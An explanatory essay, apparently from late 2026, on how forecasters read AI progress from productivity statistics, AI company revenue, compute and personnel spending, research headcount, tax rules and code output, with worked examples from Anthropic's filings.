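If no effect has appeared after three years, that rules out only a two-year delay, so the forecast barely changes. Someone certain that the delay was at most two years would have to conclude from the same evidence that capability is not high. We can't tell which view is right from Solow's example of computers or David's example of factories, because historical delays differ so much and AI may help firms adapt to AI.

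Like the executive surveys, the national figures can't be evidence against the capability of models newer than the data. But they rule out the possibility that the models of 2023 or 2024 had already transformed the economy. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since 2019, which would be very hard to explain if AI had been adding two points a year, unless growth from every other source had collapsed.

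Gradual early effects are weak evidence that AI will stay ordinary. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that the effects may be gradual only at first. An AI that assists with a few tasks and one that is two years from doing every office job could have the same effect on today's productivity figures.

Some of any rise in productivity could be a delayed effect of reorganisation that firms began with much weaker models. In the J-curve example, measured productivity jumps by 17% in year 3 even if the firm is still using the model it bought in year 1. Growth of 4% a year for several years would still be strong evidence that something important had changed, especially if it were fastest in industries that use AI heavily but don't build it.

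## AI companies' revenue as a forecasting signal

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than anything in the national productivity figures. Revenue appeals to forecasters because customers are spending their own money. A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar problems, even if the model becomes no more useful at work. It is much harder to persuade thousands of businesses to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them. Customers also try models on the ambiguous, half-explained work that benchmarks leave out.

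In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) treat revenue as a real-world measure of how useful current models are. By their count, customers worldwide were paying almost $10 billion a month for models from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic had to disclose its finances for its October 2026 share filing. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the 12 months to 30 September, up from $1.4 million over the previous 12 months (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*).

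About 93% of the first-half revenue is therefore growth since the year before. Many customers have not had long to find out whether the AI pays for itself. Repeat spending would be better evidence than first purchases, but the revenue total doesn't separate the two.

For OpenAI, forecasters mostly rely on run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion in late November and Anthropic's at $81 billion. In August, You and Bye put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year earlier. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October press report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. OpenAI could have grown very fast and still missed projections that assumed even faster growth.

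Run rates are less reliable than accounts. If a company calculates its run rate by multiplying its latest month's revenue by 12, one unusually good month inflates the annual figure. Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud platforms differently. Bye notes in a footnote that Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share. If a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $25 (an invented split), Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and OpenAI would report $75.

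### Customers, use and price

Revenue is the product of three numbers:

revenue = customers × use per customer × price per unit of use.

Better models can raise the number of customers and how much each one uses. A larger sales team can do this too, and a price change affects revenue even if the models stay the same.

Anthropic's customer numbers don't separate these factors. According to Tully, 11,900 businesses now each pay Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. Some of them are new customers, but the count also includes any existing customer whose annual bill rose from, say, $50,000 to $150,000.

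Revenue probably misses much of the growth in AI use because prices have been falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

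If a customer wanted the same work at the same quality each year, their bill would fall from $1,300 to $100. The AI would be just as useful to that customer, but the seller would lose 92% of the revenue. To keep revenue level, customers would have to use 13 times as much.

If Anthropic's average price had also fallen 13-fold, its 14-fold revenue growth would mean that use had grown 182-fold (14 × 13). The true figure is probably far lower, because many customers move to the newest model instead of buying last year's quality at this year's price. If the average price only halved, use grew 28-fold. More use doesn't always mean more finished work, since the same question can cost customers more when a model reasons for longer.

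### Better models or more customers for the same ones

You and Bye ask how much of the growth comes from better models and how much from diffusion, meaning more people adopting existing models. Diffusion slows after a few years, whereas each advance in capability may attract a new wave of customers. They expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. A forecaster who treats all revenue growth as a gain in capability is therefore also counting new customers for existing models.

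Accelerating revenue growth gives some evidence of AI progress. By You and Bye's count, combined revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then grew 3.5-fold by August 2026, from a run rate of $30 billion to $105 billion. A single standard S-shaped adoption curve can't produce this acceleration, because its percentage growth is fastest at the start and then declines. Something new must therefore have increased demand.

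Coding agents are the most likely source of the revenue growth, and You and Bye think they crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Drew reports in *How a Self-Taught Programmer Became the Father of Claude Code* that annualised revenue from Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $1 billion in December to $2.5 billion in February. The company's total annualised revenue reached $30 billion soon afterwards, so other products, or coding tools that other firms built on its models, must have brought in much of the rest.

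There is a precedent for such a jump fading. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's annualised revenue more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye think the boom in coding agents could fade in the same way unless models cross another threshold, such as handling large projects or automating office work outside programming. However, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that expecting too little has been the more common mistake lately.

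### Why revenue per employee says little about AI doing the staff's work

Anthropic's revenue per employee rose almost fivefold in a year, but that doesn't show that AI now does most of what its staff would otherwise do. Quarterly revenue went from $4.8 billion to $11.6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, and hardly anyone would claim that AI more than doubled what each employee could do in those three months. Customers bought much more of a product that Anthropic can sell again without hiring another engineer, as software companies have done for decades.

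Higher demand can raise revenue per employee, and so can higher prices. If a company charges 20% more and keeps its customers, revenue per employee rises by 20% even though nobody's work has changed.

Rented computing raises it too. A petrol station can have high revenue per employee because most of each sale pays for fuel that other people produced. Anthropic's equivalent of fuel is compute, on which it spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Subtracting that from revenue of $16.3 billion leaves $7.3 billion, so compute costs were equal to 55% of revenue. If they took the same share over the full 12 months, the $6.6 million per employee would shrink to about $3 million. (Some of that compute trained new models instead of serving customers, so the subtraction overstates what it cost to make those sales.)

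Anthropic's revenue didn't cover its compute costs in the last quarter of 2025. Tully puts the ratio of revenue to compute cost, which Anthropic calls its "compute efficiency", at 0.69 for that quarter and 2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. After subtracting compute costs, revenue per employee was negative at the end of 2025.

Revenue per employee also depends on the period chosen. The $6.6 million figure seems to divide revenue for the year to 30 September 2026 by headcount on that date. Multiplying it by the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic then employed gives $35 billion. The first three quarters of 2026 account for about $33 billion of that, leaving a plausible $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Annualizing third-quarter revenue instead would give $12.7 million per employee, nearly double. Using average headcount would also raise the figure, because Anthropic was hiring throughout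 the year.

A forecaster can't tell from a company's revenue whether AI is doing employees' work. They would need to know how much research, coding and support the company got done and how many hours people spent on it.

### The slower third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the second, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). At that rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, but growth had slowed from 141% in the previous quarter.

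| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute costs | Revenue ÷ compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.8 billion | about $3.3 billion | about 1.4 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 |
| Third | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | about 1.7 |

(The first-quarter compute figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter. The third-quarter one is from Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and may not cover exactly the same costs.)

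Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimates that Anthropic's monthly revenue barely rose between July and September. This is compatible with 45% growth from the second quarter to the third if most of the rise had happened by July. For example, monthly revenue could have been $2.9, $3.9 and $4.8 billion in April, May and June, then $5.4, $5.7 and $5.7 billion in July, August and September. These monthly figures are invented, but they add up to the real quarterly totals and fit the $65 billion run rate that Anthropic reportedly reached at the end of July.

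Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists several possible causes. OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, and people disliked three of Anthropic's releases, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Some customers may have objected to how long Anthropic keeps their data when they use its Fable model. Others have suggested that demand is seasonally weaker in the third quarter. A shortage of compute may also be a cause, since a company without spare capacity has to turn away use even if its models are excellent.

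If customers left Anthropic for Astra, Anthropic's slowdown would be a sign that the best available AI had improved, and combined revenue would be a better guide. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined run rate of about $151 billion in November, up from $105 billion in August. The August total included an end-of-July figure for Anthropic, so the increase took three to four months, an annual rate of three- to fourfold. Earlier in 2026, the annual rate was more than sixfold. Customers switching to OpenAI can therefore explain some of Anthropic's slowdown, but the two companies' combined growth also slowed.

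The difference in accounting affects even the combined revenue figure. If a customer who buys through a cloud platform moves $100 of monthly spending from Claude to an OpenAI model, combined recorded revenue falls even though the customer is spending the same amount on AI.

The unpopular releases are also related to capability, but more to Anthropic's than to the industry's. They may show that a model can score better on tests and still be worse to work with. Data terms and holidays have nothing to do with capability. A bank, for example, can turn down an excellent model because it isn't allowed to let an outside company store its clients' records. Seasonal effects are hard to check because Anthropic's revenue grew so fast in earlier years that a summer dip would barely have shown.

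A general shortage of compute looks less likely, because Anthropic's spending on it rose by more than 70% in the quarter, faster than revenue. But the new capacity could have arrived late or gone into training. Anthropic may soon have too much compute instead. Tully reports that it has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing and must pay for 70% of that even if it doesn't use the capacity. If demand falls short, the company will have reason to cut prices to fill the capacity, and its revenue could then rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how good its models are.

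Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. November's run rate of $81 billion, or about $6.8 billion a month, is roughly 18% above the August and September average in the example, so growth has probably resumed.

### From revenue to a date for automated coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a crude first attempt to forecast a date from revenue in *AI Futures Model* (2025). It took the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and extended the trend until revenue reached $100 trillion, most of the world economy. That requires 5,000-fold growth, which would take roughly six years at this rate, to around the end of 2031. The group admitted that there was "something silly about this", as every earlier fast-growing technology sector had levelled off, but thought the extrapolation deserved some weight because AI could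 in principle do everything.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) has a nearer target, called the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

They start by relating revenue to capability instead of to the calendar. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a single scale based on many benchmarks. In August the index stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. The annualised revenue of the leading AI developer (leaving out suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia) had grown tenfold for every 15 points, so

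future revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15).

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect revenue growth to slow soon and assume it is currently five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, with the index rising 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold for about every 18 to 21 points the index gains, instead of every 15.

They then guess the leading company's revenue when it has just built an Automated Coder. The formula converts this revenue into a capability level, and the group's larger model estimates when AI will reach that level. Relating revenue to capability lets the model account for a slowdown in data-centre building, or for AI speeding up its own development, which extending the revenue trend over time could not do.

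A hypothetical company earning $80 billion a year, with revenue growing sixfold a year, would reach $300 billion in about 9 months and $2 trillion in about 22. Raising the guessed revenue level nearly sevenfold therefore moves the forecast date by only 13 months. If revenue merely doubled each year, the two dates would be 1.9 and 4.6 years away. A poor guess about the revenue level thus causes only a modest error in the date while growth stays fast, but a much larger one if growth slows.

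In August, the revenue method gave a date similar to those from two other methods. One uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The other uses uplift, which is how many times more work a person gets done in a given time with AI than without it. After combining all three methods and adjusting for what the model leaves out, Kokotajlo put the median date for an Automated Coder at November 2027, Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance of a date before June 2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070.

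### Why its forecasters prefer uplift

The forecasters give uplift the most weight because its endpoint is clearer than revenue's. Nobody knows what a company's revenue would be when it no longer needed programmers, but forecasters should be able to estimate roughly how much faster coding would be. Kokotajlo's simple version starts with an uplift of 2 and assumes that the part above 1 doubles every 5 months until uplift reaches 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model, in which AI also speeds up its own development, gives an earlier date.

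Their inputs for uplift are also uncertain, since they rely partly on surveys of AI company staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The time horizon is easier to measure, but METR, which tests what AI systems can do, criticises how heavily the group's earlier model depended on it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Changing one assumption about how the trend would speed up could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR argues that more direct measures, such as uplift, allow tighter forecasts.

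Kokotajlo found it striking that the three methods agreed, since the dates came from guesses about separate inputs. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three methods use the same model of how fast capability will grow, and a mistake there would move all the dates together. The same people also chose the inputs with a forecast already in mind. They acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming it, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

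### Objections to using revenue

Several readers of the AI Futures Project blog doubted that revenue is a good guide to capability. One argued that competition could hold revenue down while capability kept rising, if enough companies offered models close to the best. Prices would then fall towards the cost of compute, and even an AI that could do all of a company's programming might earn its maker little. Adding the leading companies' revenues together, as You and Bye do, corrects for customers switching between them but not for all of them cutting prices.

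Another reader, who trusted revenue least of the three methods, objected that much of the revenue in 2026 came from companies' trial projects and from computing deals that suppliers had financed, so revenue could keep rising without any gain in capability. The concern about trial projects is fair. Supplier financing can inflate revenue only indirectly, by letting an AI company sell below cost, because the investment itself is not revenue. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's sales did not cover its compute costs, but by the second quarter of 2026 they covered them twice over, which weakens the financing objection.

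The AI Futures Project concedes that its formula ignores how much compute companies devote to serving customers and how much profit they make on it. Another problem is that revenue and capability rose steadily over the same few years, as did the number of salespeople and the public's familiarity with chatbots, so a formula based on either of those would have fitted past revenue about as well. The forecasters try to allow for this by assuming slower growth than in the past, but the size of that adjustment is a judgement.

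Revenue also leaves out models that companies use before selling them. Anthropic deployed its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, so for six weeks its engineers could use an AI that had no customers. The Automated Coder is defined by what an AI company could do internally, so revenue may be a late signal of it.

The group's own record also includes a case where revenue came close to the forecast but uplift fell far short. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, which it has since compared with events. In one comparison in 2026, leading companies' revenue was at 80% of the predicted level but uplift was at only 17%, according to a comment on Second Thoughts. Part of the uplift gap is because the forecasters later lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began. Even so, someone watching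 only revenue would have thought the scenario was nearly on schedule, although programmers at AI companies were getting much less help from AI than it had predicted.

In November, weeks after Anthropic's weak quarter became public, the forecasters moved their dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) based the change on a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

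## Research spending and research staff

Revenue comes from models a company has already built. To estimate how quickly the next ones are coming, and how much AI is helping to build them, forecasters also look at research spending and research staff. But both are inputs to research and don't measure its results. A company that doubles its research budget has shown that it can raise the money and expects the research to pay off, but it may not discover any more than before.

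### Progress per unit of effort

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compare what research achieves with what goes into it:

research productivity = rate of progress ÷ research effort.

Suppose 100 researchers improve a model's score on some test by 10 points a year, or 0.1 points per researcher. The company then hires another 100, and the score improves by 20 points a year. Progress and staff have both doubled, so research productivity is still 0.1. If 125 researchers had achieved the 20 points, research productivity would have risen by 60%, to 0.16, and AI might be the reason.

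Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise wouldn't look like extra research. They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity often falls like this as the easier ideas run out, so AI can be making a real contribution even when measured productivity is flat. For example, if harder problems would have halved productivity, but AI doubled what each researcher got done, measured productivity wouldn't change.

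AI also makes it unclear what to count as research effort. Suppose a company keeps its 100 researchers, triples its compute and makes progress twice as fast. Progress per researcher has doubled, while progress per unit of compute has fallen by a third. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who quotes only one can make the company look either very efficient or wasteful.

How productive research looks depends just as much on the unit of progress. In August 2026 the best models were gaining about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Anthropic's compute costs had nearly quadrupled in a year, so points gained per dollar were probably falling steeply. But revenue had grown much faster than the index, which suggests that customers value a point near the top of the scale far more than one lower down. The same research looks much more productive when progress is measured by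 what customers will pay for.

### Three measures from inside AI companies

Chan and colleagues propose several measures of how far AI has automated AI research. Three of them use figures that companies mostly record already: the number of researchers, the split of compute between uses, and the capital share of research spending.

A company reporting how many researchers it has would break the number down by team and seniority, and show how widely their performance varies. Fewer researchers could mean that AI was doing more of the work, but funding, the job market and changes of strategy also affect headcount. A widening gap between the best researchers and the rest could mean that some were benefiting much more from AI than others. But performance is hard to measure, and substitutes such as salaries or the number of code changes can understate the contribution of a researcher who works for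 a year on one important idea.

A company would report how it splits its compute among training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and internal inference, which means running finished models for its own staff. If internal inference grows faster than customers' use, AI is probably doing more of the research. Comparing the two helps because a growing company uses more compute for everything. But the ratio of internal inference to customers' use can mislead, since it doubles if customers' use halves and internal inference stays the same, even if the research hasn't changed. More efficient models can also shift the split, and two companies may put the same job in different categories.

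The capital share is a percentage:

capital share of research spending = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100.

Total research spending includes pay, compute and other costs. Suppose a company spends $600 million on research compute, $300 million on researchers and $100 million on everything else. Its capital share, which here is compute's share of the total, is 60%. If the company replaces $100 million of researchers' pay with $100 million of compute for AI agents, the share rises to 70%. The share also rises to 70% if the company keeps every researcher and buys another $333 million of compute for a bigger training run (933 ÷ 1,333).

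Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and add that the share can rise because compute gets more expensive or a company wastes it. They suggest reading the share together with the split of compute, which would show whether the extra money went to training or to running agents.

Even research with a capital share of 100% could still depend on human labour, because the price of a chip includes the pay of the people who designed and made it. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure, the network-adjusted capital share, which accounts for this labour by estimating how far research could continue without people anywhere in its supply chain.

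Most of these measures are also lagging indicators. Companies would report the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company selling shares may instead be tempted to exaggerate it, although investors can sue over misleading statements.

### A worked example from Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's share filing allows a rough version of this calculation. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.152 billion on personnel, so the compute share of the two was

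8.945 ÷ (8.945 + 3.152) = 74%.

This differs from the capital share of research because the compute figure includes serving customers and the personnel figure includes salespeople and lawyers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, by the company's estimate, less than a third of the compute served customers. Suppose research used two-thirds of the compute, or about $6 billion. Ignoring other research costs, the capital share would be 65% if all personnel spending went to research and 88% if only a quarter did.

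Anthropic's compute cost $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Personnel costs rose by 486% over the following year, so they must have started at about $0.54 billion.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | First half of 2026, without the rise in stock pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $8.95 billion |
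| Personnel | about $0.54 billion | $3.15 billion | about $1.25 billion |
| Compute share of the two | 81% | 74% | 88% |

The compute share fell in a year when AI was writing more and more of Anthropic's code. Anyone who used it as a measure of automation would wrongly conclude that people were doing a larger share of the work.

The compute share fell because stock pay grew. Stock pay rose by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million, according to EconoTimes. If stock pay had stayed at its 2025 level, the compute share would have risen to 88%.

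Anthropic attributed the increase in both kinds of pay to its growing headcount, but its rising valuation probably contributed too. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, puts the valuation at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Under US accounting rules, the cost of most share awards depends on what the shares are worth when the company grants them. Granting 1,000 shares to a new engineer costs more after the price has gone up, even if the engineer does the same work as a colleague hired a year earlier. The compute share can therefore fall just because investors have become more optimistic about AI. Excluding stock pay isn't a good solution, because without it Anthropic would have to pay its staff more cash.

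The price of compute also distorts the ratio. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute was under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the short-term price was 50% higher. The same capacity would then have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year commitments, and the $1.7 billion difference, about a sixth of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill, would have bought no additional computing.

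Other items are hard to classify. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operating costs for the quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. An analyst who counts these charges as a staff cost will get a lower compute share than one who doesn't, although the charges have nothing to do with who does the research.

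The compute share will probably rise over the next year because of existing contracts. According to Sacra, Anthropic has commitments of $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, and nearly all of its commitments are for compute and infrastructure. If all of that $69.8 billion became compute costs that year, and annual personnel costs were $12.6 billion, double the first-half rate, the compute share would be about 85%. Forecasters who know about these contracts should hardly change their forecasts if the share reaches that level.

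### How other AI companies divide their spending

Epoch AI has compiled comparable figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Its 2025 figures for Anthropic come from press reports and combine staff costs with other costs.

| | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Research compute as a share of research compute and staff |
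|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | 72% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | up to $2.9 billion | at least 59% |

Low local pay could explain the Chinese companies' high compute shares, so the shares don't show that these companies had automated more of their research. If a team spends $60 on compute for every $40 on pay, compute is 60% of the total. A team that does identical work at half the pay spends $60 on compute and $20 on pay, so its share is 75%. Comparing one company with itself over several years avoids some of this problem but not all of it, as Anthropic's stock pay shows.

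Outsiders can estimate total compute spending fairly well. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, which it called "somewhat speculative", add up to $6.8 billion of compute for 2025. Anthropic's later disclosures imply about $7.3 billion. It spent $4.4 billion in the first nine months and about $2.9 billion in the fourth quarter, based on revenue of $2.0 billion and $0.69 of revenue per dollar of compute.

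The split of compute between uses is harder to check. According to Epoch AI's figures, research took 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. If less than a third served customers in early 2026, the research share may have risen even though sales had multiplied. More work by Anthropic's own agents could explain such a rise, but so could bigger training runs or a drop in the compute needed to serve each customer. The two estimates may also differ in what they count as research.

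Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on serving customers. Only a minority of the research compute went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. A forecaster who judged OpenAI's research effort by the size of its published models would therefore have missed most of it. Chan and colleagues point out that spending estimates don't show these uses in fine detail, so we can't tell from them how much of the compute ran AI agents doing research.

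OpenAI's costs grew to $34 billion in 2025, and it paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to reporting relayed by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of compute but also takes a share of its revenue, so the payments are a poor guide to how much compute OpenAI bought and an even poorer guide to how OpenAI used it.

### Why staff numbers can rise as AI does more

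Rising headcount may not be strong evidence against automation. Anthropic grew 5.6-fold, from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to EconoTimes. Yet Anthropic warned in its amended filing that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for research progress that AI has dramatically accelerated.

Total headcount is growing partly because the company needs more people to sell and support Claude as its sales grow rapidly. But research staff could also grow, even if AI were doing most of the research.

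Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb explain why in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In work of this kind, one bad step can ruin the whole product, so the quality of each step multiplies the value of the others. When AI takes over some steps, people have more time for the rest and do them better.

In an invented example, a researcher has 40 hours for a project with four steps: choosing a question, writing the code, running the experiment and interpreting the result. The quality of each step is proportional to the hours the researcher spends on it, and ten hours gives a quality of 1. Any step that AI takes over also has a quality of 1. The project's value is the four qualities multiplied together.

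| Steps done by AI | Researcher's hours on each remaining step | Quality of each remaining step | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | none | none | 1 |

When AI does three steps, the project is worth four times as much as without AI. Handing over the last step too would cut the value back to what it was without AI, so the company has good reason to keep the researcher, and to hire more if it has enough compute and enough questions worth asking. This changes only when AI can do the last step about as well as a person who spends all week on it. Real research doesn't improve in proportion to the hours spent, so the gains would be smaller, but researchers would still become more valuable before AI could replace them.

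The argument doesn't guarantee more jobs. If the only step left for people is deciding what to investigate, a few senior researchers might be able to do it for hundreds of agents, and the company might run out of compute before it needs more senior researchers. Junior researchers, who mostly write code and run experiments, could be worse off while their managers' pay rises. A company-wide headcount would show none of this, so Chan and colleagues want figures by team and seniority.

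Anthropic's pay is consistent with its employees becoming more valuable. Its personnel costs for the first half of 2026, divided by its September headcount, come to almost $600,000 per employee. The true average was probably higher, because the company had fewer staff in the first half. But the rising share price inflated these costs, and rival companies were bidding for many of the same scarce researchers, so pay could be this high even if AI hasn't made them more productive.

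Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing these measures. Suppose AI does 95% of the work on a project almost instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed. The project then takes about a twentieth of the time. If AI takes over the last 5%, the automated share rises by only five points, but people's working speed no longer limits the project.

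Growth in research staff is weak evidence about how much research AI is doing. A rapidly expanding AI company would probably hire researchers whether AI did 30% of their work or 80%, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A large fall in research staff would be much more informative if the company's models kept improving quickly. Even then, a forecaster would have to rule out the possibility that the company had run short of money and was still releasing the results of earlier research.

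### Research budgets outside the AI laboratories

Large technology firms report research costs every quarter, but those costs include much besides AI research. Meta's research and development costs rose by about 31% in 2025, to around $57 billion, while its headcount grew by about 6%. Microsoft's rose by 10%, to $32.5 billion, in the year to June 2025, while its headcount stayed at about 228,000. Meta was offering AI researchers enormous pay packages and rapidly building data centres. These are simpler explanations for its spending growing faster than its staff than the possibility that machines are taking over research.

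Reported research spending depends partly on accounting choices. A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it. If it buys $10 billion of servers for research and expects them to last five years, it records $2 billion a year. If it decides they will last five and a half, the annual cost falls to about $1.8 billion, although the researchers are using the same machines. Meta made such a change at the start of 2025. Amazon's figures are even harder to compare because it reports research together with the cost of running much of its infrastructure.

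Software companies spend most of their research money on developers' pay, so AI could affect their research budgets by changing how many developers they need. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in late 2024 that the company would not add software engineers in 2025 because AI had raised their productivity by more than 30%. A flat engineering budget would be consistent with that explanation, but also with slower sales growth at a mature company. To choose between these explanations, a forecaster would need to know how much software the engineers finished. Some companies also record part of their development costs as an asset and spread them over several years, so reported research costs can change even when the work does not.

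Drug companies' budgets are the least useful of these. When a drug company buys a smaller firm for its unproven medicines, it may have to record much of the price as a research cost straight away. Merck expected a charge of about $9 billion in 2026 for buying Cidara Therapeutics, which was developing a drug to prevent flu. Merck's research costs could therefore rise by billions of dollars even if its scientists ran no extra experiments.

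Successful AI could also raise drug companies' spending. Testing medicines on people costs far more than finding promising molecules on a computer. If AI doubled the number of molecules worth testing, a company might run more trials and spend more. The results would take years to reach patients or to count in any measure of progress per unit of research effort.

### Section 174 and the cost of hiring developers

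A US tax rule affected research hiring at almost the same time as ChatGPT. Until 2022, companies could deduct research costs from taxable income in the year they paid them. A 2017 law changed Section 174 of the tax code so that, for tax years starting in 2022 or later, companies had to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and 15 years for research abroad. The rule explicitly covered software development.

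Suppose a small company earns $1 million in 2022 and spends all of it on American developers. It would owe no tax under the old rule because it made no profit. The new rule lets it deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because a fifth of the cost is deductible each year and the first year counts as half. Its taxable income is therefore $900,000, and at the 21% federal rate it owes $189,000. If its income and spending stay the same, its taxable income falls to $700,000 in 2023 and $500,000 in 2024, as more of the earlier costs become deductible. Its tax over the three years totals $441,000.

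The rule mostly affected the timing of companies' tax payments, and a company with steady spending would eventually deduct everything. But a growing company's deductions kept lagging behind its spending, and a start-up might not survive long enough to use its remaining deductions. Many of these companies had good reason to hire fewer developers in 2023, when their managers were also first trying ChatGPT.

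Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, for tax years starting in 2025 or later. It also let companies deduct the costs left over from earlier years, either at once or over two years. The company in the example would have $2.1 million of these leftover costs. Profitable companies could therefore pay less tax in 2025 and 2026, which left them more money for developers or compute. Companies must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years, so the law favours hiring at home.

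These changes affected companies' tax payments and cash flow. The research costs that companies report to investors follow separate accounting rules, so they did not fall when the tax deduction did. An analyst who sees a software company's cash flow rise in 2025 could easily credit AI for an increase that came partly from a tax cut.

The tax rule can't explain the shortfall in young workers' employment outside computer occupations, because pay for workers such as customer-service agents isn't normally a research cost. It is a more plausible alternative to AI as an explanation for the weak market for software developers between 2022 and 2024. Its reversal could make developer hiring recover even while AI takes over more of developers' work.

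## Code output and the speed of research inside AI companies

Research budgets and staff numbers measure what goes into AI research. Anthropic now also publishes figures closer to its output, including how much code its engineers produce. Research acceleration, meaning how many times faster AI is progressing than in an earlier reference period, is more useful to forecasters. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, while outside evaluators estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

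### Counting code

Anthropic counts the lines of code that its engineers merge into the company's shared codebase. The number of lines per engineer per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level, according to Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*. The company's October share filing put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times.

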